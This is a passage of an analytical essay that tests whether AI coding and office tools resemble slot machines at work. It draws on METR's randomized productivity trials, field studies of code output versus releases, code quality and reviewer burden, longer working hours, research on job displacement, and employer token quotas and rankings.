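Programmers who stay up all night with coding agents usually feel that they got a lot done. Work is a good place to test the slot machine comparison's fourth claim, that users lose on average, because researchers can time tasks and count what teams finish.

### METR's 2025 trial

The METR trial that Thomas cites did find an average loss. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects averaged ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code.

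Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without it. The tasks took two hours on average, and the developers earned $150 an hour.

When the coin flip allowed AI, they could use any tool or none. Most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. Becker and colleagues calculated the effect of AI as:

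S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Developers took an estimated 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The raw averages showed a 34 percent slowdown, but the coin flips had by chance assigned slightly longer tasks to AI, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers corrected for this.

The developers had expected the opposite, and so had the economists and machine learning experts whom the researchers asked for forecasts. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the percentages work out like this:

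| Source of the figure | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before each task | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 71 minutes |

Glyph's theory of selective memory explains only part of this error, because the developers were too optimistic before they started, and the experts, who had no part in the work, were even more optimistic. The developers seem to have begun with a widely shared belief and then failed to correct it. Their forecasts predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer (a correlation of about 0.6), so they misjudged only the effect of AI.

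Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting, waiting, reviewing the results and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, which suggests that they had less to gain from help when they were already experts. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

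The 19 percent slowdown resembles a slot machine's hold, the share of bets the machine keeps, in that it is an average loss that users didn't notice. But the hold is the same for every player, while the slowdown varied with the developer, the project and the model, and it didn't last.

### A follow-up without its keenest users

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The method was the same, but the pay changed to $50 an hour.

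| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the trial can't show that AI saved time. METR thinks it probably did, and by more than the trial estimated, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do a random half of their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

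As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves 4 percent of the time on seven of them and 50 percent on the other three, which the developer keeps out of the trial. The trial would record a saving of 4 percent, but the saving over all ten tasks would be about 18 percent.

The developers mostly gave practical reasons for refusing. One compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That is closer to dependence than to compulsion, in which people lose control over their use. But the comparison assumes that AI is faster, and developers' beliefs about speed were badly wrong in the first trial. The pay cut probably also made people less willing to do slow work.

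METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to build things that weren't worth building before, such as an interactive dashboard.

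METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value. The researchers looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two measures. They could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people they emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, although nobody had to pay.

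The newest design avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

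This pilot didn't compare AI with working by hand. But for Fable 5 to only break even with working alone, Opus 4.6 would have had to make people about 1.8 times slower, and the early 2025 tools made them only 1.19 times slower. Fable 5 is therefore unlikely to slow people down on average on this task. However, the pilot was small, and much other work lacks the immediate feedback of this task, where a stopwatch shows whether a change has helped.

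### From more code to finished work

Field studies cover far more people than the trials, and they generally find that AI increases the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matches each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Adopters might still have been about to start a busy project, but the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. As a check, the paper also runs the same test on non-AI coding tools.

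The table gives the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
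| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Each release therefore took about 13 times as many lines of code and twice as many commits as before. As Thomas warned, someone who judged their progress by the amount of code on the screen would greatly overestimate it. There was still a gain, because the number of releases did increase.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by bottlenecks. People still have to review the code and prepare the release, and extra code can't easily replace that effort. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when they can't replace each other at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. If code (A) and human effort (H) had equal weight, which is a simplification, the output of one stage would be:

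output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If human effort stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and multiplying it by ten or more raises output by 26 percent.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. From mid-2025, the number of new apps rose on three of them and changed little on the fourth, but people's total use of new apps in the three months after release didn't increase on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

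Company data show a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. The number of completed work items and projects didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase in output of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back more changes for revision.

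Neither study found that teams with AI finished less work. Their estimates don't subtract the price of the tools, but Anthropic says Claude Code costs $150 to $250 a month on average, which the value of a few hours of a programmer's time would cover.

Demirer and colleagues report that most studies of other office work, including customer support, law, consulting and writing, find gains of 15 to 50 percent on particular tasks. Most of those studies tested early chatbots and autocomplete tools. People gain less when they can't judge the result themselves. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers in which AI helped everyone equally with brainstorming, but when they had to carry out the work, people whose skills were far from the subject did 13 percent worse than experts.

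People still need to judge the output of newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A draft that falls short can still save time if the person who asked for it notices what is missing. Many people are confident in their results, though. According to Platformer, 92 percent of daily AI users in a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers reported being more productive than their peers.

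### Can finished work be a loss disguised as a win?

At work, the equivalent of a slot machine's loss disguised as a win would be a result that looks finished but takes more time to check, repair and understand than it saved. The first METR trial found something like this on average, since developers believed they had saved time when they had lost it. The remaining question is whether extra work after delivery can turn an apparent gain into a loss.

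Several studies find such drawbacks. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that agents raised the number of commits by 28 to 38 percent. They also raised cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, by 53 percent in projects that had no written instructions for AI tools saved with their code, and by 27 percent in projects that did. The instructions may help, but careful teams may also be more likely to write them.

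*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, cites records of 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. By May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than individual output. The gains in output may still have outweighed the added problems. For example, if a team's output rises by 20 percent on a 40-hour week, it gains eight hours' worth of work, while if its time spent on bugs doubles from one hour to two, it loses one hour.

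CircleCI, a company whose service builds and tests software automatically, analysed 28 million runs. O'Reilly reports that activity rose by 59 percent, while the median team's activity on its main version of the code fell by 7 percent. Only 70.8 percent of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. A failed build is an obvious loss because the developer sees an error message. The faults Barnett found in agents' changes are much more like disguised losses, because they had passed review and needed fixing later.

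Not every study finds lower quality. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, describes a University of Chicago study in which companies using Cursor's agent by default merged 39 percent more pull requests, and the rates at which developers later fixed or reversed changes did not get worse. These measures would miss working code that nobody understands.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested understanding directly in *(Im)Paired Programming* (July 2026). They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

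The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add new features with only the chatbot to help. Nobody had told them in advance about either test.

Participants with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They did only slightly better at adding features, even though the agent had given them better code to start from. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of that first version, they did worse.

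The seven students who approved the agent's edits file by file got 78 percent of the questions right, compared with 62 percent for the six who accepted edits automatically. These groups are tiny, and the first group had also scored higher on a background quiz.

The students recognised that they understood their code less well when they used the agent, but they still preferred it because it was quick and easy. One rarely reviewed its changes despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". Choosing speed over understanding may be reasonable for a course exercise, but it would cause many more problems for a company that has to maintain the same program for ten years.

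Sometimes one person's use of AI takes up a colleague's time. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on tokens, 55 percent of the 299 people who answered said they handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. Two groups compared in the study each reported that their own tools had saved them a median of nine hours in the past week, a figure that leaves out the time their colleagues lost. A slot machine player gets both the false celebration and the loss, but at work one person may enjoy the feeling of having finished while a colleague spends the afternoon checking the result.

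### How professionals supervise agents

Close supervision can expose a disguised loss before it causes damage. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (December 2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience.

Eleven of the 13 developers were creating new features, and all of them controlled the design by writing the plan themselves or correcting the agent's draft. Nine developers, all working within their expertise, carefully reviewed every change by reading the edited code, running tests and trying the program by hand. One gave the agent a detailed plan and told it to "do just step 1".

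Three people working on unfamiliar tasks supervised the agent differently. They let it write code without necessarily reading it, and watched what the program did and which decisions the agent made. Two of them refused to let it install extra software. This kind of supervision can catch a program that misbehaves on screen, but it is less likely to catch a hidden security fault, which people who know the subject least are most likely to miss.

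Survey respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time. They rated agents as suitable for simple, well-described tasks and unsuitable for complex ones. They also enjoyed working with agents more than without them, with an average rating of 5.1 out of 6.

The study's evidence doesn't fully support its title. Huang and colleagues recruited respondents from people active on AI projects on GitHub, and 6 percent of those contacted answered. Developers may also check more carefully while researchers are watching. Unlike slot machine players, these developers can improve their results by paying attention, though every minute of checking raises the cost of a try in Glyph's formula.

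### Longer hours and tired workers

Several studies suggest that some people work later when they use AI, even if it saves them time. Multitudes, a company that helps businesses track software work, studied more than 500 developers. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that they merged 27.2 percent more pull requests and that their commits outside their usual hours rose 19.6 percent. Since output grew faster than late commits, evening work may not have become a larger share of the total, although one figure counts pull requests and the other counts commits.

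*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) did find that the share of developers' activity far from their normal working hours rose after they adopted AI, from 7 to 11 percent. Their company had ordered them to double their output. They were also active on 0.6 weekend days a month instead of 0.3, and the time between their first and last recorded activity of the day grew by about 40 minutes.

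These figures overstate the extra hours. If someone works from nine to six and saves one change a day, the records show a single moment of activity, but if they save five, the same day looks several hours long. Extra days explained only about a fifth of the increase in pull requests by April 2026, and most of the increase came from doing more in a day.

LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026) cites a study of 163,638 employees by the ActivTrak Productivity Lab and attributes to AI a 46 percent rise in productive hours on Saturdays and a 58 percent rise on Sundays between 2023 and 2025. Most people work little at weekends, so a large percentage increase may amount to a few minutes. ActivTrak's researchers also found that high performers were adopting AI and doing more, and some of them might have worked more weekends without AI.

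The same article describes how work can grow without anyone ordering it. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, observed a US technology company and published their preliminary findings in Harvard Business Review. Workers sent prompts during lunch, between tasks and just before leaving their desks, so they had fewer breaks. They also took on work that had belonged to others or that they had kept putting off. Engineers then had to coach colleagues who had started vibe coding and review their code. The most enthusiastic users took on the most work, and the researchers warned of burnout once the excitement faded.

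In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 31 percent of technical workers who used agents said the agents increased their mental load, and 51 percent said the agents reduced it. Mental load was almost unrelated to the hours people thought they had saved (a correlation of 0.11), so someone can feel they have saved a lot of time and still end the day mentally tired. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired".

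A commit timestamped eleven at night could reflect compulsion, workload or enthusiasm. The Berkeley findings point to enthusiasm that turns into workload, as people start extra tasks because they can and then have to review, repair and explain the results. At the company that demanded twice the output, that demand is an obvious reason to stay late. One developer told LeadDev that nobody had told him to work late but he couldn't get himself to leave the computer, which sounds more like compulsion.

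None of these studies of working hours tested whether people could stop, though some late-night coders have. LeadDev's *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026) describes a founder who had been skipping sleep, then began closing his laptop at six every evening and found that his work improved.

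## Jobs, pay and who decides that AI is used

The founder who closes his laptop at six can do so because he sets his own hours. Most people who use AI at work have an employer or client, who may want the output more than they do. A slot machine involves no such third party, because nobody buys the result of a spin. An AI tool can produce code, reports and pictures that someone will pay for, often the user's employer or client.

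People can lose their jobs to AI whether or not they use it. None of the four slot machine claims covers this harm, called labour displacement, in which a technology takes over jobs or tasks that people used to do.

### Can a tool that often fails replace people?

Cory Doctorow calls chatbots slot machines and also warns that employers use them to replace staff. In the Pluralistic post that made the comparison, he contrasts correcting a chatbot's code with helping an intern, who may become a good colleague. He says a programmer who corrects a chatbot is either improving a product meant to take their job or wasting effort on one that can't learn. These warnings seem to conflict, because a tool that rarely gives good results should be a poor substitute for a worker.

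One way to reconcile them is that employers may cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. Doctorow gives this explanation in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, where he says that AI companies' salespeople persuade bosses to fire people and replace them with AI that can't do their work. He also expects the AI investment bubble to burst and most of the companies to fail. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, objects that Doctorow misunderstands what AI is and is wrong to expect companies to reverse the job losses once the bubble bursts. The 2026 success rates support Miessler on the first point, since coding agents now complete a sizeable share of tasks that would take a person most of a day.

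The other way is that a tool may be good enough for only some tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI halves the time needed for 40 percent of a ten-person team's work and is useless for the rest. The team saves 20 percent of its hours, so eight people can do what ten did. A team member who tried the tool on everything would be right to report that it failed more often than it worked. Whether two people lose their jobs depends on demand. If cheaper work brings in 25 percent more orders, the team needs ten people again.

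An analysis by the bank Goldman Sachs fits this second account. *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank found no link across the whole economy, but a productivity gain of about 30 percent in two specific uses.

If companies are cutting jobs because they expect AI to do the work, the losses could occur wherever managers believe AI vendors' claims, and some companies would later have to rehire. If AI is replacing people at particular tasks, the losses should be concentrated in jobs made up of those tasks and should last.

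### Payroll records and layoff counts

The best-known evidence that AI takes jobs concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, meaning how many of a job's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

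Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 workers at the start), up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of job losses across the economy.

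The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and base pay did not adjust. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Where they mostly use it for help doing the task themselves, employment was flat or rising. The second account predicts this pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the routine, easily checked work that used to justify hiring beginners, while making experienced staff more productive.

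They describe their findings as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the gap. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for an occupation's education level, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. But the gap persists when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the argument that high rates caused it.

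*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a Danish study, found no effect of chatbots on workers' earnings or hours, even among people who used them every day. Its estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. The researchers surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, all in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development, journalism and customer support. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, so the researchers could compare users and non-users before and after chatbots appeared.

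Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This seriously weakens the claim that chatbots took over young people's tasks. Something else may have caused the decline, or firms may have stopped hiring beginners because they expected to adopt AI tools later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that comparing adopters with non-adopters can miss such anticipation, as well as effects that spread from one firm to others. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, and the American gap kept growing after that.

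Companies have attributed fewer layoffs to AI than the debate suggests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. American employers laid off about 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone, so the AI total equals about four days of layoffs at that rate. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which is how the Stanford data suggest young workers are losing out. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway but blamed on AI.

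Using a model meant to capture the wider effect, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. A year of losses at that rate would be less than a tenth of one percent of American jobs. The bank also estimates that construction jobs connected with data centres have risen 319,000 above trend since 2022. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few of the affected graphic designers and customer service staff could easily take them.

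The monthly figures support the first account. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counted a record 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. The tools did not get worse in that time, so companies' announcements probably depend on budgets and expectations as much as on what AI can do. A few large employers can also change a single month's total substantially. Andy Challenger of the same firm said in April that AI was taking the money for these roles, whether or not it was taking over the work. If he is right, a company can cut jobs to pay for AI even if the AI never does that work.

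Goldman expects larger job losses later. The bank estimates that up to 9 percent of workers could lose their jobs during the transition to AI, and that most of the disruption would come in a downturn (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during each of four recessions since the early 1980s and did not recover. The political writer Richard Hanania is more sceptical. He lists reasons why a manager might keep staff whose reports AI could write, including "To have people to boss around" and to have someone to share the blame.

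People who do lose their jobs may face serious hardship. Goldman found that people from AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find work, and that those aged 35 and over are the worst affected (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). Older workers seem less likely than young ones to miss out on a job because of AI, but they have a harder time once they are laid off.

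### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

Glyph attributes disagreement about AI to selective memory, while Doctorow explains it in terms of power. Doctorow borrows the word "centaur" from the study of automation, where it means a person assisted by a machine, like a human head on a strong and tireless body. In a reverse centaur, the machine is in charge and the person assists it.

Both of Doctorow's examples are freelance writers. In 2025 the publisher Hearst issued a summer reading guide full of books that a chatbot had invented. The writer named on it was practically the only author of the 64-page supplement. The journalist Jason Koebler had once compiled similar lists as an intern, in a team of three supported by an experienced journalist and a fact-checking department. Doctorow thinks nobody could have done that work alone without AI, and that the writer's real job was to take the blame for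 its mistakes.

The other freelancer is Doctorow himself. He wanted to quote something he had heard on a podcast but couldn't remember which one, so he used the AI model Whisper to transcribe 30 hours of audio on his laptop. He searched the text, then checked the quotation against the recording. He chose the tool and the task, and he could have stopped at any time.

The distinction between centaurs and reverse centaurs depends on who decides that AI is used, so it doesn't show whether a tool saves time. Doctorow accepts that centaurs may make poor choices about AI. Someone who prompts until five in the morning for their own amusement is a centaur. Some of the people he would call reverse centaurs may get more done than before. One person can also be both. In *The Reverse Centaur* (2026), the developer Matt Blodgett says he enjoys handing tedious tasks to an assistant but finds it depressing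 when agents write all the code and engineers only grade it.

Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes a study that offers some evidence that choice matters. Researchers spent nearly two years observing two divisions of a law firm. The divisions were almost identical in size, pay and type of work, and had the same AI tool for drafting documents. One manager presented the tool to the paralegals as a way to work faster. The other asked the paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted time to do. The paralegals in the second division used the tool 58 percent more and experimented with it 70 percent more.

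They also got training, weekly lunches to exchange tips and time set aside for exploring, so the study can't separate the effect of choice from the effect of support. But if the tool's unpredictable results were the main reason people kept returning to it, the manager's approach should have mattered less. The same team interviewed 184 employees at three companies and found that people whose employers required them to use AI felt their work had lost its meaning.

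### Quotas and token rankings

Some employers count prompts or tokens and reward the people who use the most. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measures what happened when a large medical-device company required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its AI assistant. More people tried the assistant, but queries per person clustered at the threshold, and 31 percent of all queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

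The company then halved the target to 100, branch by branch, which let the researchers compare branches that had changed with those that hadn't. Queries fell by 30 percent, and repeated or off-task ones made up about 90 percent of the fall. Useful queries hardly changed, and sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7 percent.

Employees at technology companies behaved similarly. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes a ranking of Meta's 85,000 employees by the tokens they used, which gave top users titles such as "Token Legend". An employee built it independently, though the company had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The top user averaged 281 billion tokens, which would cost $1.4 million at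 $5 per million. The employee who built the ranking took it down two days after the press reported on it.

*'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon staff ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. Amazon had told them that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several thought managers were watching it anyway. Amazon later ended the ranking, saying the ranking had done its job of encouraging people to use AI. Employees told 404 Media that they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. One had cheated after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

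Some Chinese employers enforce their targets for AI use. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes an internet company in Shenzhen that wants AI to generate more than 80 percent of its programmers' code and lowers the quarterly ratings of those who fall short. Programmers there post screenshots to argue that the system has wrongly counted AI code as handwritten. Another company requires its designers to make 18 stickers a week with AI, twice their previous workload, and they may have to generate an image dozens of times to get a usable one.

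Those designers try again and again for an unpredictable result, as critics of AI describe, but they do it because their employer demands it. Heavy use at a company with a quota is therefore poor evidence that a product is compulsive. It also does not show that the product is useful, although Axios reports that companies treat token use as a sign of productivity.

Employers have an argument for pushing people to use AI. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson who worries about the rankings, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. In Denmark, about 40 percent of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them at work. Where employers encouraged their use and supplied both a tool and training, 93 percent had used them, and 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. But results from encouragement may not apply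 to quotas, and the workplaces that encouraged chatbots may have had more to gain from them in the first place.

Complying with demands to use AI can also harm an employee's reputation. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors trusted the reports of 68 percent of employees who had not used AI and 24 percent of those who had.

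Some companies are changing how they push staff to use AI, and The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) attributes the shift to rising costs. The chief executive of Cognition, which sells a coding agent, told Fortune (2026) that employers should rank people by output instead of tokens. Some workplaces still require staff to use a set number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms, according to Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article. The summary also cites a survey in which more than half of employees said they had less say over new technology at work than they wanted.

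### Four people at the machine

The same repeated prompt can be a hobby, a cost or an order, depending on who is paying and who decided to send it.

| Person | Who pays | Who chooses | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler | The player | The player, unless they have lost control | The casino, on average |
| Subscriber | The user, in fees and time | The user | The user, if the tool helps; the seller, if the fee covers its costs |
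| Employee with a company tool | The employer in money, the employee in time | Mostly the employer | The employer, if output rises; the seller, if it charges by the token |
| Freelancer | The freelancer, in fees and time | The freelancer, within the client's price and deadline | The freelancer at first, then possibly the client |

The subscriber resembles the gambler most, since both pay and choose for themselves, although a flat-fee seller gains nothing from extra prompts.

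An employee doesn't lose their own money on a failed prompt, and may not share in the gain from a successful one. In Denmark, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks, and their pay did not rise on average. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved into a new occupation than for other workers, but there were too few of them to change the average.

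Some employers also profit when AI sells. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have invested heavily in AI, and nearly half of Amazon's recent profits came from a rise in the value of its stake in Anthropic, according to Roytburg. An engineer at Meta told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that the token ranking might have been a way to collect records of real work for training the company's next coding model. This is one person's theory, but it matches Doctorow's worry about workers improving the product that may replace them. Some Chinese workers told Huxiu's reporter that they leave the AI's mistakes uncorrected because they share this worry.

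Some programmers at small Chinese companies pay for their own AI tokens. One said that heavy use costs him 500 to 1,000 yuan a month out of his wages. He said his employer gets the efficiency gains and the model company gets the money, while his workload stays the same.

Freelancers can keep the time they save with AI, but perhaps only for a while. Suppose a writer earns $300 for an article that takes six hours, or $50 an hour. With AI the article takes four hours, so the writer earns $75 an hour, leaving aside the price of the tool. If enough other writers speed up too, clients may cut the fee to $200, which brings the writer back to $50 an hour. A writer who still works without AI then earns about $33 an hour, and so is under some pressure to use it even though no one has set a quota.
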